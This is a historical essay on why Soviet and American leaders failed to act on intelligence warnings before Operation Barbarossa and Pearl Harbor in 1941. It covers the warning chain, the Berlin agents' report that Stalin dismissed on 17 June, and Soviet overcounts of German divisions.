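# Ignored intelligence warnings before Operation Barbarossa and Pearl Harbor

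## The two surprise attacks of 1941 and the steps from a secret to an action

Operation Barbarossa, the German invasion of the Soviet Union, began on 22 June 1941. On 7 December, Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the United States Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii. Both attacks surprised the defenders, although Soviet and American intelligence officers had spent months gathering secret evidence that war was coming. Historians still disagree about why that evidence did so little to help.

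### The German invasion of the Soviet Union

German artillery opened fire on Soviet border positions at 3:15 a.m. According to Origins' *Operation Barbarossa*, Germany and its allies had assembled nearly 3.7 million men, 3,350 tanks and nearly 3,000 aircraft in three army groups, which headed for Leningrad, Moscow and Ukraine. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Invasion of the Soviet Union, June 1941* instead gives more than three million German soldiers and 650,000 Finns and Romanians, on a front from the Baltic to the Black Sea. The historian Robert Citino, in the National WWII Museum's *Operation Barbarossa*, counts 3.5 million Germans and nearly 700,000 allied troops. The Soviet Union was not short of soldiers. The Red Army had some 5.5 million men, and 228 of its 304 divisions stood in the invaders' path.

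Soviet planes stood in neat rows on their airfields, and German bombers destroyed up to 40 percent of the front-line air strength in the first few hours, by Origins' estimate. Even the Soviet official history, which *The Period 22nd June to 5th August 1941* cites, gives a loss of at least 1,200 aircraft on the first day. By December the Red Army had suffered four million casualties, including three million men held in German prison camps.

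Nobody can say how much of this an earlier alert would have saved. Between 1936 and 1941 Stalin had killed, imprisoned or dismissed more than 25,000 senior officers, and only half of the officers serving in 1941 had finished any formal military schooling. A few days' notice could not have fixed that, though it could have given the air force time to disperse the planes it had parked in rows.

Germany and the Soviet Union were formally at peace. Their foreign ministers, Joachim von Ribbentrop and Vyacheslav Molotov, had signed a treaty in Moscow, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *The German-Soviet Non-Aggression Treaty (August 23, 1939)*. Each country agreed that for ten years it would not attack the other or join a group of powers aimed at it, and would settle disputes by friendly talks or arbitration. A secret protocol divided Eastern Europe into German and Soviet spheres,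 with a line through Poland along the rivers Narew, Vistula and San. Both countries invaded Poland in September 1939, and from then on their armies faced each other across a common frontier.

The partnership soured during 1940. Molotov went to Berlin in November, where Hitler proposed that they partition the British Empire, and Molotov answered that Germany should first deal with Soviet grievances. Moscow then sent a long list of conditions for joining Germany's alliance with Italy and Japan, but Berlin never replied. On 18 December Hitler signed Directive 21, the first operational order for the invasion. It is less clear when he decided to invade. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum dates the decision to July 1940, while Origins says he was still undecided when Molotov visited. The difference affects how one reads the early warnings, because there was no signed order for spies to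 obtain before mid-December.

Stalin thought a German invasion was possible, but he did not believe Hitler would start one while Britain was still fighting. He saw the German build-up on his border as a bargaining tactic in ongoing trade talks.

### The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor

The Japanese strike force put to sea on 26 November 1941 with six aircraft carriers. It kept radio silence for some 3,500 miles and launched its planes from about 230 miles north of Oahu, the Hawaiian island where Pearl Harbor lies. The attack began at 7:55 on a Sunday morning, which was 1:25 in the afternoon in Washington. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Pearl Harbor, December 7, 1941* explains that Hawaiian clocks then ran five and a half hours behind those on the east coast.

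The attackers came in two waves totaling 353 aircraft. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Pearl Harbor Attack* lists five battleships sunk, three more damaged and 188 planes destroyed. Some histories list four battleships sunk, and the difference is probably a ship that was beached, since Navy Region Hawaii writes "sunk or beached". The dead and missing came to 2,403, including 68 civilians, and another 1,178 people were wounded. Japan lost 29 planes and fewer than 100 men. The fleet's three aircraft carriers were all away from the harbor. According to the Department of War, Admiral Husband E. Kimmel, the fleet's commander in chief, had sent two of them to deliver planes to Wake Island and Midway. The fuel tanks and repair yards also survived.

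Japanese forces struck Hawaii, the Philippines, Guam, Wake Island, Midway, Malaya and Hong Kong in the same offensive, so an American officer could have correctly expected war that weekend without expecting an attack on Hawaii.

The dispute that led to the attack on Pearl Harbor was first about China and then about oil. Japan had been fighting a full-scale war in China since 1937, for a time using American steel and petroleum. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Path to Pearl Harbor*, President Franklin D. Roosevelt cut off shipments of scrap iron, steel and aviation fuel in July 1940, and Japan responded by moving into French Indochina. A year later Japan occupied southern Indochina, within reach of British Malaya and the oil of the Dutch East Indies. Roosevelt then froze Japanese assets in the United States (on 26 July according to the museum, 25 July according to ibiblio's timeline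 of documents), which in effect ended the sale of American oil to Japan.

Most of Japan's oil came from the United States. Macmillan's *The Attack on Pearl Harbor* puts the share at almost 80 percent, while another Macmillan textbook puts it at over 90 percent and says Japan had reserves for about a year and a half. Japan could withdraw from China or seize oil elsewhere before its reserves ran out. Talks continued through the autumn, but Washington insisted that Japan withdraw from China and Indochina, and Tokyo refused. On 26 November, the day the strike force sailed, American officials handed the Japanese a ten-point statement that repeated the American position. By then, according to Macmillan, American military intelligence knew that Japan was planning an attack but did not know where.

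### Who collected the intelligence and who decided

In Moscow the decision rested with Joseph Stalin alone, who led the Communist Party and, from May 1941, also the government. The defence commissar, Semyon Timoshenko, and the chief of the General Staff, Georgy Zhukov, ran the army, but they needed Stalin's consent to put it on a war footing.

Two services supplied most of Stalin's foreign intelligence. The NKGB, the state security commissariat under Vsevolod Merkulov, ran civilian spies through a foreign branch headed by Pavel Fitin. The NKGB had split off from the NKVD early in 1941, and some historians still use the older name for Fitin's service. Filipp Golikov headed military intelligence, the Intelligence Directorate of the General Staff (later the GRU). Its main task was to estimate the German order of battle, meaning which units existed, how strong they were and where they stood.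 Border guards also reported what they learned from captured saboteurs and from agents on the German side of the frontier.

Golikov's predecessor, Ivan Proskurov, had insisted on telling Stalin the truth. Stalin dismissed him in July 1940, and the regime shot him in October 1941. Golikov prospered. Steury (2006), reviewing *What Stalin Knew*, a book by the retired CIA officer David Murphy, says that Golikov suppressed or altered reports that did not fit Stalin's preconceptions. Intelligence officers in Moscow could easily see that following Golikov's example was safer than following Proskurov's.

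American authority was more scattered. Roosevelt was commander in chief. Below him, the War Department, under Henry L. Stimson, controlled the Army and its air forces, and the Navy Department, under Frank Knox, controlled the fleet. General George Marshall was the Army's senior officer, and Admiral Harold Stark was the Navy's. Each department had its own intelligence staff, and no independent agency combined their findings with those of the diplomats.

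Codebreaking was the main American intelligence asset. In 1940, Army codebreakers had solved PURPLE, the cipher machine Japan used for its most secret diplomatic messages. Intelligence from such decrypts was called MAGIC. It covered Tokyo's messages to its diplomats, which contained much less information than the Japanese navy's messages to its ships. The navy used its own codes, including one the Americans called JN-25. The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* reports that American codebreakers got useful results from JN-25 only after the attack.

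Stalin both read the reports and gave the orders. On the American side, the people who read the diplomatic decrypts were in Washington, while two commanders several thousand miles away in Hawaii controlled the guns, radar sets and patrol planes. Kimmel commanded the Pacific Fleet, and Lieutenant General Walter Short commanded the Army's forces on the islands, whose duties included defending the naval base.

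### The warning chain

A secret has to pass through seven steps before it leads to action. Suppose a baker's nephew overhears two men in a bar planning to break into the bakery on Friday night (collection). They use slang he only half understands, so a friend explains it (decoding or translation). Someone connects the conversation with the van that has been parked behind the shop all week and concludes that the threat is real (analysis). The nephew leaves a message, and it reaches the baker before Friday (delivery). The baker has to believe it, although his nephew has been wrong before (belief), and decide to hire a watchman (decision). The watchman then has to turn up on the right night at the right door (execution).

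The warning chain has seven steps: collection, decoding or translation, analysis, delivery, belief, decision and execution. A failure at any step can leave the defender unprepared, so the surprise alone does not show which step failed. If each step independently worked nine times out of ten, the whole chain would work slightly less than half the time. Real steps are not independent (a leader known for shouting at messengers will get fewer messages), but the arithmetic shows how a country can be surprised even when competent people staff every post.

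*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) uses Pearl Harbor and the Yom Kippur War of 1973 to argue against plans that depend on a clear final signal. Copple argues that missing a single link in the chain is plausible and has happened repeatedly.

Believing a warning is one of the seven steps, and it does not guarantee the next. Jack Davis, a CIA specialist on analysis, reviewed the public record of the attacks of 11 September 2001 in *Strategic Warning* (Davis, 2003). He concluded that officials had received and believed a general intelligence warning of a major attack. They still did not take protective measures to match.

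### Strategic and tactical warning

The general kind of warning in that example is called strategic warning. For the events of 1941, it means evidence that an enemy is preparing for war, without a sure time or place. Tactical warning is evidence of a particular attack at a particular time and place. The baker has strategic warning when break-ins on his street double, and tactical warning when he hears of a break-in planned for Friday night. Usage varies, and an older CIA text also called *Strategic Warning* cites an official American definition tied to the imminence of an attack. Davis's broader sense fits 1941 better, because both governments had months of evidence but far from enough to establish a date.

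The two kinds call for different responses. Davis compares a government to a homeowner who cannot know when a burglar will come but can still install good locks, outdoor lights and an alarm. He argues that even the best intelligence service cannot prevent every tactical surprise, and that strategic warning exists to limit the damage.

### Signal and noise

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter supplied the terms most writers now use. A signal is evidence that points to the coming attack, and noise is the irrelevant or misleading evidence that surrounds it. Her 1962 book *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* blamed the surprise more on noise than on missing signals. The National WWII Museum quotes her description of the attack as "presaged by a mass and variety of signals".

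These labels are a problem because people attach them afterwards. In January 1941 Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, reported a story from the Peruvian minister that Japan planned a surprise mass attack on Pearl Harbor in the event of trouble with the United States. People now recognise this report as a signal, but at the time it was second-hand diplomatic gossip, and the United States lacked the agents in Japan to check it. In the Soviet case, by contrast, Steury faults Murphy for treating too much of what reached Stalin as warning, and points out that German troop movements in July 1940 did not necessarily have anything to do with an attack.

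Some noise is disinformation, which is false or selected information that one side plants to mislead the other. A leader who knows that his enemy is planting lies also has a reason to distrust true reports.

### The action threshold

Even a leader who fully understands a warning must decide whether to act on it, because an alert uses resources and carries risks. The action threshold is the probability of attack above which an alert is worth those resources and risks. If a watchman costs the baker 100 dollars and would prevent a loss of 2,000, hiring him makes sense whenever the chance of a break-in is above one in twenty. A baker who thinks his nephew is probably mistaken, and puts the chance at one in ten, should still hire the watchman. Saying that a leader "did not believe" a warning therefore doesn't fully explain why he failed to act. The explanation must also include how likely he thought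 an attack was and what he thought he would lose by preparing.

The threshold for acting on a warning depends on the measure. Spacing out parked aircraft takes little effort, so it makes sense even when an attack seems unlikely. Full mobilization has a higher threshold, especially if a leader fears, as Stalin did in June 1941, that it will provoke an attack. In Hawaii, a prolonged alert would have worn out crews and patrol planes and interrupted training. False alarms also raise the threshold. Davis lists officials' memories of them among the reasons they delayed acting on a sound warning.

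### Disbelief or another step

The surprise attacks of 1941 are usually explained by leaders' disbelief in the warnings, and on the Soviet side the number of warnings seems to support this. By one count that Steury cites, Stalin received 87 separate, credible warnings during 1940 and 1941. BBC News' *Barbarossa Hitler Stalin* (2011) relays a claim by the Russian historian Arsen Martirosyan that Soviet intelligence named the exact or nearly exact date 47 times in the last ten days before the invasion. Martirosyan, a former KGB officer with a record of defending Stalin, made the claim in a newspaper interview and still holds that reliable evidence was lacking. Such counts also depend heavily on what the person counting accepts as a warning. Although Steury is cautious about individual reports, he holds Stalin alone responsible for ignoring the intelligence.

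But HistoryNet's review of the same book by Murphy says that some intelligence never reached Stalin and that other reports reached him in altered form. Those are failures of delivery and analysis, though fear of Stalin's disbelief may well have caused them. At Pearl Harbor, according to Navy Region Hawaii, the last indications of the attack, including a radar detection of the approaching planes, did not reach the people in command, so disbelief can hardly explain why they did not act on them. The National WWII Museum puts more weight on gaps in intelligence collection and on a failure to imagine that anyone would attack such a well-defended base.

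The warnings of 1941 may have failed at different steps, some because the men in charge disbelieved them and others for different reasons. The case for disbelief is strongest in Moscow. Five days before the invasion, Stalin rejected a report from his own service's source in Berlin.

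## The Berlin agents' reports and Stalin's verdict of 17 June 1941

The report that Stalin rejected came from two Germans who worked in Berlin ministries and opposed the Nazi government. Soviet intelligence code-named Harro Schulze-Boysen, an air force officer, "Starshina" (a Russian rank close to sergeant-major) and Arvid Harnack, an economist, "Corsican". They had been warning Moscow of a German attack since the autumn of 1940. Their reports mixed accurate news with guesses and at least one story that German officials had planted.

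### Two opponents of Hitler inside the ministries

A CIA file on Manfred Roeder, who prosecuted both men in 1942, places Schulze-Boysen in the Air Ministry's attaché group, which he joined after his promotion to first lieutenant. His post was junior, but he could see papers and hear officers talk about their work. He did not attend the meetings at which Hitler and his generals settled dates. Harnack was a senior civil servant in the Economics Ministry and had an American wife, Mildred Fish. Because Germany meant to exploit the territory it conquered, economic officials had to start planning before the army moved, and Harnack could hear about their plans.

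Both men were amateur spies who belonged to a loose network of friends in Berlin who argued about politics, handed out forbidden leaflets and helped Jews escape. Their Soviet contact, who called himself Alexander Erdberg, taught Harnack to encipher messages with an agreed book, and in May and June 1941 he delivered several radio sets to the group. A few messages reached Moscow by radio, but the group never managed regular radio contact. Before the invasion they mostly passed information to Erdberg in person, and the NKGB's Berlin station telegraphed it to Moscow.

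The service receiving the reports was inexperienced too. In *Soviet Intelligence in World War II*, a memoir written in 1970, Fitin recalled that Moscow had brought home almost all its station chiefs in 1938 and 1939, and that many of them fell victim to the purges. Fitin had joined the foreign branch in October 1938, after six months of training, and was running it by May 1939.

His branch passed much of what it received to its superiors without combining it into an overall judgment. The archive catalogue in the Presidential Library's *June (before June 22)* lists two notes that Merkulov, the NKGB's chief, sent on 5 June to the Party's Central Committee and the commissariats for foreign and internal affairs. One enclosed an informant's report from Helsinki about German divisions moving east, and the other a report from Berlin about German officers receiving Lithuanian émigrés. Meltyukhov's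 history of prewar Soviet policy, *Упущенный шанс Сталина. Советский Союз и борьба за Европу*, argues that Moscow's intelligence services had too few capable analysts to filter out German disinformation. Stalin therefore did much of the analysis himself, one report at a time.

### What the two men got right and wrong

In the autumn of 1940 Harnack reported that an officer of the German High Command had told him Germany would go to war with the Soviet Union early in the new year, after occupying Romania. Germany invaded in June 1941, later than the officer had predicted.

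Schulze-Boysen's information was more detailed. Leopold Trepper, who ran a Soviet spy network in western Europe, wrote in a 1977 memoir, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Red Orchestra*, that at the start of 1941 Schulze-Boysen reported plans for massive bombing of Leningrad, Kiev and Vyborg. Trepper was not in Berlin and wrote long afterwards, but Russian archives contain similar material from the spring. According to Khristoforov's *Первые дни войны по документам Центрального архива ФСБ России*, a study based on security service files, the NKGB learned from an agent in early April that the German air staff had finally approved its plan for attacking the Soviet Union. The agent was almost certainly Schulze-Boysen.

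The German planners wanted to hit railways and bridges first, to keep Soviet reserves from reaching the front. They also planned to bomb large cities, factories in Moscow, power stations and the airfields along the western border. They expected little from a general attack on industry, because Soviet factories were spread over too large an area for bombing to disrupt the economy quickly.

Moscow could check part of this. On 22 April Merkulov reported that the planners in Berlin were relying mainly on photographs from German flights over Soviet territory. A week earlier, a Soviet fighter had forced a German military aircraft to land near Rovno. Its two airmen tried to blow it up, but Khristoforov writes that investigators recovered exposed film and the remains of three aerial cameras. The film showed the railway station at Shepetovka and the country around Malin, some 90 kilometres from Kiev.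 Investigators also found scraps of a map with a red line, apparently the plane's route, across the Zhitomir and Kiev regions. These finds confirmed that Germany was photographing places an invader would need to know about, though they did not prove that Hitler had decided to invade.

The accuracy of the target lists is harder to judge. On the first day of the war, the Luftwaffe committed up to half of its aircraft in the east to destroying the Soviet air force and struck 66 airfields in four border districts. By Khristoforov's figures, the Soviet Union lost 1,200 planes that day, 900 of them on the ground. The spring reports had listed those airfields among many other targets. By mid-June, Schulze-Boysen's list no longer included the airfields and put Moscow factories and a power station first, so anyone who used it to place anti-aircraft guns would have defended the wrong places.

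Both men also reported that Germany would present an ultimatum before it attacked, though Hitler's circle never seriously considered one. In *Канун войны*, an article on Soviet miscalculations in 1941, Gavrilov identifies the ultimatum story as a German deception that reached Moscow through Starshina and Corsican as well as through a known double agent. The two Berliners made the story more credible because they usually sent serious information. They were repeating in good faith what people around them believed, and some of those people had been deceived.

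The expected date of the attack kept changing. Gavrilov lists forecasts from across the Soviet services of 15 or 20 June, some day between 20 and 25 June, 21 or 22 June, and finally 22 June alone. He thinks the repeated changes and the reservations attached to the dates increasingly irritated Stalin. In the interview *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*, the historian Kirill Anderson similarly says that Moscow knew Germany was preparing for war, but the warnings gave different days and sometimes contradicted one another. When a predicted date passed without an attack, Stalin could not easily tell whether the agent had been wrong or Germany had postponed, and each missed date made the next forecast less convincing.

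### The report of 17 June

The Russian document collection *1941 god* (1998) prints the report that provoked Stalin's answer. Merkulov sent it to Stalin and to Molotov, the foreign commissar, on 17 June. It had two parts, one from each of the Berlin agents.

Schulze-Boysen, the source in the German air staff, reported that Germany had completed all its military preparations for an attack and that "the blow may be expected at any time". He said the first bombing targets would be the Svir-3 power station, Moscow factories that made aircraft parts, and car repair workshops. He added that Hungary would take an active part and that some German fighters were already on Hungarian airfields.

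Harnack, the source in the Economics Ministry, reported that Germany had appointed the heads of economic administration for the Soviet territory it expected to occupy. He named the men chosen for the Caucasus, Kiev and Moscow. They had joined the armed forces and left for an assembly point in Dresden.

Stalin wrote his reply to Merkulov on the covering note. Using an obscenity, he suggested sending the "source" in the German air staff back to his mother, and called him a disinformer, not a source. Gavrilov mentions only Stalin's "rude reaction", and attributes the warning that an attack could come at any time to Harnack, code-named Corsican. Stalin's mention of the air staff suggests he meant Schulze-Boysen, since Harnack did not work there.

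Stalin's insult did not address Harnack's half of the report, which was arguably the stronger. Germany might have massed troops on the border and spread rumours of war simply to frighten Stalin into concessions, but it had much less reason to choose an economic chief for Moscow and send him quietly to Dresden. A deceiver could still have invented the appointments, but because the report gave names and a place, a sceptical analyst could have tried to verify them.

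### Fitin's account of the meeting

Fitin remembered that Merkulov called him in during the night of 16–17 June and told him that Stalin would see them both at one o'clock. Stalin greeted them with a nod but did not offer them a seat, and he walked about, puffing on his pipe. Their report lay on his desk among piles of others. He said he had read it, and that it seemed Germany was planning to attack the Soviet Union. Neither visitor answered. Three days earlier, the Soviet newspapers had printed an official statement that Germany was keeping to the non-aggression pact.

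Stalin then asked what kind of man the source was. Fitin replied that he was a German who shared their ideals, worked in the Air Ministry and was very well informed. Fitin added that the source had called an emergency meeting with his Soviet contact as soon as he learned when Germany would attack, and that the service had no reason to doubt him. After a long pause Stalin went to his desk, turned and said, "Disinformation! You are free to go." Merkulov and Fitin returned to their headquarters and immediately sent a telegram asking the Berlin station to check the message. They had received no answer when the invasion began.

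The memoir and the document agree that the source worked in German air headquarters and warned of an attack, that the warning reached Stalin, and that Stalin called it disinformation. In Fitin's version, the message from Berlin reported Hitler's final decision to attack on 22 June, but the report in *1941 god* gives no date for the attack.

The document is the better evidence, because Merkulov's service produced it at the time and Stalin wrote on it. Fitin wrote 29 years later, for an anniversary of Soviet foreign intelligence, when every Soviet reader knew the date of the invasion. He may also have confused the report with a separate telegram that Soviet military intelligence received from Berlin at 8:35 p.m. on 16 June, which described persistent talk in High Command circles of an attack between 22 and 25 June. *А. Я. Вышинский и советская доктрина международного права* (Tomsinov, 2025)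 prints the telegram's text. Schulze-Boysen may also have given his contact a date that never reached the final report, but nothing in the document supports this.

The setting of the meeting, the pacing and the spoken verdict come only from Fitin's account. Stalin's note makes the verdict credible, though he could have written the note without meeting anyone. Fitin's description of his fear also seems believable. He recalled going in thinking that Stalin might dislike something and leave any of them in "quite an unenviable position".

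The message Stalin rejected warned of a blow "at any time" but gave no date. Had it named 22 June, it would have been close to a full tactical warning, with five days to prepare. The vaguer warning was still no reason to wait, since the bombers might come that night, and it was enough to justify easy precautions such as dispersing aircraft.

Even a definite date might not have persuaded Stalin. Gavrilov describes a report of 21 June that gave the following day as the date of the attack, based on what it called reliable information. Stalin wrote on it that this was an English provocation, and ordered his officials to find and punish its author. The story warrants some caution because Gavrilov takes it from a 1990 article by Pyotr Ivashutin, a former head of Soviet military intelligence who was defending his service's record.

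Stalin was wrong about Schulze-Boysen himself. The Gestapo arrested Schulze-Boysen and Harnack in 1942, and the Nazis hanged both men that December. Fitin vouched for his source, but that didn't settle whether the report was true, because a loyal agent can still pass on a false story, as the ultimatum shows. Stalin made the opposite mistake of treating a report that might contain planted material as proof that its source was a fraud. In Fitin's account, neither man went through the report item by item to ask which parts could be checked. The warning chain failed at belief, after the report had been delivered, but weak analysis earlier in the chain had made the report easier to disbelieve.

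### Sorge's warnings from Tokyo

Richard Sorge, a German journalist who spied for Soviet military intelligence, got his information from the German embassy in Tokyo. He reported that an attack was expected around mid-June, and officers in Moscow filed the message with suspected provocations. The Presidential Library also lists a telegram from Tokyo, dated about 20 June, on the inevitability of war, which matches his reporting. Trepper writes in his memoir that Sorge sent Moscow a copy of the Barbarossa directive in December 1940, but Meltyukhov finds that Soviet intelligence learned neither the directive's exact contents nor its code name. He adds that Sorge's reports contained many errors and that Sorge unwittingly passed on German disinformation from the embassy.

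### Counting the warnings

Popular accounts often replace this uneven record with a single large number. Writers commonly credit Barton Whaley's *Codeword BARBAROSSA* (1973) with a count of 84 warnings. Steury cites a count of 87 without naming who made it, and notes that Whaley had far less access to Soviet documents than David Murphy later did. A total from 1973 therefore depends on what a Western researcher could find by then, and it cannot show how many reports reached Stalin.

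Martirosyan's count of 47 dates in ten days is also hard to check. Greenspan (2016), in *When Stalin Was Caught Napping*, repeats the number with the word "purportedly" and doesn't say who counted. It would mean almost five such reports a day, though there were certainly several. The Presidential Library lists a telegram from Sofia, dated 20 June, about a possible clash on 21 or 22 June, and the Berlin telegram of 16 June gave a range of four days. Whether either belongs in the total depends on what "nearly exact" means. The report that Stalin cursed would count according to Fitin's recollection of it, but not according to the document itself.

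A count of warnings can hide errors in the reports it includes. On 29 December 1940, eleven days after Hitler signed the directive, the Soviet military attaché in Berlin reported that Hitler had ordered preparations for war with the Soviet Union and would declare war in March 1941. Learning this so soon was a remarkable success. Moscow asked for confirmation, and the source replied in January that the information came from a highly secret order, which he had not seen himself. He now expected war in the spring, after Germany had defeated Britain. But Meltyukhov shows that much of the detail was wrong. The directive told the army to finish its preparations by 15 May and to be ready to defeat the Soviet Union before the war with Britain ended. A reader who trusted the whole report would have concluded that the Soviet Union was safe as long as Britain kept fighting, which Stalin already believed.

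Some totals may include events unrelated to an invasion. Steury cites Hitler's visit to the battleships *Bismarck* and *Tirpitz* at Gotenhafen, the Polish port of Gdynia, in May 1941.

Matching reports were also hard to assess. Soviet agents in several capitals talked to diplomats who also talked to each other, so a single rumour could reach Moscow through several agents and look like independent confirmation.

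Even independent reports differ enormously in weight, depending on how much more likely each would be if Germany meant to attack than if it was bluffing. Suppose, using invented percentages, that Moscow would receive a report of troops near the border with a probability of 90 percent before an attack and 80 percent during a bluff. Each such report multiplies the odds of an attack by 90/80, or 1.125. If news of an economic chief for Moscow has a probability of 50 percent before an attack and 5 percent during a bluff, that one report multiplies the odds by ten. It would take about twenty independent reports of the first kind to have the same effect, so adding up warnings is a poor way to measure evidence.

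A count of the warnings also leaves out the reports that pointed the other way. Meltyukhov complains that editors have mostly published the reports that later events confirmed, often to show that the spies did their job and Stalin did not. The less reliable reports remain unknown, so the published record looks clearer than the one Soviet officials had. Meltyukhov goes further than Steury and concludes that Soviet intelligence never obtained an unambiguous answer about German intentions for the summer of 1941, which is a fair description of the reports as a whole.

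Some reports gave the correct date partly by luck. According to the *Analytical List of Documents*, a guide to captured German diplomatic papers, the German naval attaché in Moscow reported on 24 April that the British ambassador was predicting war for 22 June. Hitler did not settle on that date until 30 April.

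## Soviet military intelligence and the count of German divisions

Filipp Golikov's Intelligence Directorate put much of its effort into the German order of battle, because divisions were easier to verify than a predicted date of attack, which nobody could check until it came. Each division brought some 15,000 soldiers, with their horses and trucks, into towns where people could see them. By May 1941 the directorate was reporting more than 100 German divisions facing the Soviet Union, an alarming number that was also too high.

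### How officers identified a division

The directorate pooled reports from its own agents and military attachés, the frontier military districts, the NKVD's border troops and the NKGB. Military Review's *Intelligence service. The first three months of 1941* describes how the directorate condensed these reports into summaries for the country's leaders and the districts. According to HistoryNet's review of Murphy's book, the railway security police also supplied information.

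*Sowiecki wywiad strategiczny a sytuacja wojskowa na ziemiach polskich w latach 1940-1941* (Kołakowski, 2004) describes how Leopold Trepper's network in France and Belgium learned about German troop trains from French railwaymen. At a party in the spring of 1941, Trepper's people met an engineer who had been building fortifications on the German-Soviet border, and he told them the German army was preparing to attack.

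The surest way to identify a division was to read its orders, but the Soviets had no source in the large German army headquarters, according to Military Review's *Intelligence about German troops near our border*. Instead, observers read the numbers on soldiers' shoulder straps, noted the colours that marked each branch of the army, collected rumours and questioned people who had crossed the frontier. An analyst who knew which division a regiment belonged to could infer the presence of the whole division from a few soldiers.

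The method often failed. In July 1940 the border troops reported the German 39th Infantry Regiment at Jarosław in southern Poland, but the regiment belonged to the 26th Division, which spent the whole year from May 1940 in France and Belgium. Military Review checked 69 mentions of numbered units in the directorate's first summary of 1941 and found only 14 correct. One of the wrong entries was the headquarters of a 192nd Infantry Division, which never existed.

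These checks come from a series of articles that compare published Soviet reports with German army maps. The articles argue that bad intelligence misled the Soviet leaders, which gives their author a reason to dwell on errors. The unit-by-unit comparisons are useful, but the articles are too quick to treat nearly every mistake as a German trick. Germany did plant unit numbers. In September 1940 its high command told the Abwehr, German military intelligence, that the army would decide which real regimental numbers the Abwehr could leak. But some mistakes had innocent causes. Military Review's *1939-40 Reconnaissance about German troops near our border* notes that divisions leaving for the front kept a reserve battalion at their home garrison, where observers could mistake it for a full regiment.

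Soviet sources reported a tank regiment at Allenstein in East Prussia, and officers in Moscow rechecked and confirmed the report. The town had no tanks, but it housed the headquarters of a tank group, one of the four large armoured formations that would lead the invasion. Military Review suggests that the sources had seen staff officers in tank uniforms.

In late May the border troops counted 101 to 111 German divisions on the Soviet frontier, close to the directorate's figure for the same areas. But both relied on the same kinds of observation and exchanged material, so both could easily have made the same error. The border troops' total included ten cavalry divisions, although the German army had only one.

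### The count from March to June 1941

The directorate's figure for German divisions near the border rose from 70 in early March to 107 in early May and to 120–122 on 31 May. Military Review's *1941. Intelligence about the headquarters of the German armies and tank groups* cites an agent code-named Costa, who on 19 May reported 120 divisions in Poland alone.

Part of the rise between March and May came from counting a larger area. The directorate had long defined the border grouping as the troops in East Prussia and former Poland, including units up to 600 kilometres from Soviet territory. In April it added the nearer parts of Romania and then Carpathian Ukraine, which Hungary held, and in May it added Slovakia.

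German maps show 83 to 86 divisions near the frontier in late May, so the Soviet count was at least 40 percent too high. The error was far worse for tank and motorised divisions. The directorate listed 14 tank and 13 motorised divisions when Germany had three or four tank divisions in the area and no motorised ones.

Germany held its fast troops back until the end of the buildup. Between 28 May and 22 June it moved about 37 more divisions to the frontier, nearly 31 of them tank or motorised. The 3rd Panzer Division needed only about four days to drive from the old Polish border to its assembly area. By 19 June, Soviet intelligence had noticed five to seven new divisions, four of them mobile.

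The Soviet estimate of mobile divisions was therefore about right in the last days of peace. Soviet officers listed about 31 on 19 June, and the German maps show about 28. Real divisions in other places had replaced the ones the directorate had imagined in May. A Soviet officer who believed that 27 mobile divisions had been there for weeks could not have known that most of the German armour had only just arrived.

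An NKGB officer named Sedov travelled around Zamość, in south-eastern Poland, just before the invasion. In a report of 20 June, he described infantry, artillery, airfields and depots but mentioned no tanks. According to Military Review, his route ran close to or through the places where a German tank force was assembling. The Germans had closed such areas and threatened to shoot intruders.

On the evening of 22 June, the Intelligence Directorate of the General Staff issued *Intelligence report No. 1*, which claimed that the day's fighting had confirmed the directorate's data of 20 June. The report's estimate for Finland was good. It gave the Finns up to 18 divisions, and they mobilised 16 divisions and three brigades. *Military Review* compares the report's figures for German forces with the actual ones, which come from maps of 19 June for the first two rows.

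| Area | Soviet count of German divisions | Real number |
|---|---|---|
| East Prussia | 29 | 38 |
| Warsaw direction | 31 | 41 |
| Southern Poland | 48 | 37 |
| Slovakia and Carpathian Ukraine | 13–15 | 0 |
| Romania | 33–35 | 7 |
| Total | 154–158 | 123 |

The Romanian figure probably includes troops far from the Soviet frontier, which inflates the total. The regional errors did more harm than the error in the total. Soviet intelligence undercounted the Germans in the north and centre, where they would advance on Leningrad and Moscow, and overcounted them in the south. It missed two tank divisions that had been in East Prussia since the autumn of 1940. The report of 31 May also placed 11 tank and motorised divisions in the Lublin–Kraków region, where Military Review's *1941 German mobile troops in the general government* finds none.

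### The size of the whole German army

The directorate also overestimated the German army as a whole, and had done so since before Golikov's tenure. Meltyukhov shows that at the end of 1938 it credited Germany with 7,300 tanks, when even eight months later Germany had only 3,474. Later estimates started from the inflated ones and grew. In February 1941 the directorate forecast 285 to 295 German divisions by spring, and by June it estimated 286 to 296. The actual total on 22 June was about 209.

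This second error made the German force in the east look like a smaller share of the army than it was. The 121 divisions that the directorate counted there on 31 May were 42 percent of its estimated total of some 291, but would have been 58 percent of the true total of 209. The inflated total also left about 170 divisions elsewhere, enough to make a campaign against Britain look like Germany's main effort. Germany actually had about 86 divisions outside the eastern build-up on 22 June.

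In late May the two mistakes happened to cancel out, because about 41 percent of the German army was then in the east. In June they hid most of the German move east. By 19 June the real share had jumped to about 58 percent, but the Soviet figures implied about 44 percent, hardly more than in May.

The inflated total also affected Soviet war plans. In September 1940 the General Staff estimated that Germany had 243 divisions and would use about 173 of them against the Soviet Union. The war games of January 1941 assumed similar numbers. A border force of 121 divisions therefore looked incomplete. The directorate saw roughly one new division arrive every three days, and at that rate the missing 52 would have taken about five months. An officer who trusted these figures could reasonably expect no attack that summer, although Germany could attack with fewer divisions than Soviet planners expected.

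Military Review goes further and calls it frivolous to say that Soviet leaders expected war on 22 June. That judgment is too generous to those leaders, because more than 120 German divisions could do terrible damage whether or not another 50 were on the way.

### Golikov's report of 20 March 1941

Golikov's best-known report dealt with German intentions. It opened by saying that most agent reports of a war that spring came from British and American sources, whose aim was to damage relations between Moscow and Berlin. It then listed ways Germany might attack. One, from an anonymous letter to the Soviet embassy in Berlin, aimed the main blows at Kiev. Another, from the Kiev Military District, included a drive from East Prussia into the Baltic republics. A third, from an agent in February, had three army groups advancing on Leningrad, Moscow and Kiev, which is close to what happened in June.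 Military Review's *1941. Where was the 16th Army preparing to redeploy?* counts a fourth variant and dismisses it as fantastic.

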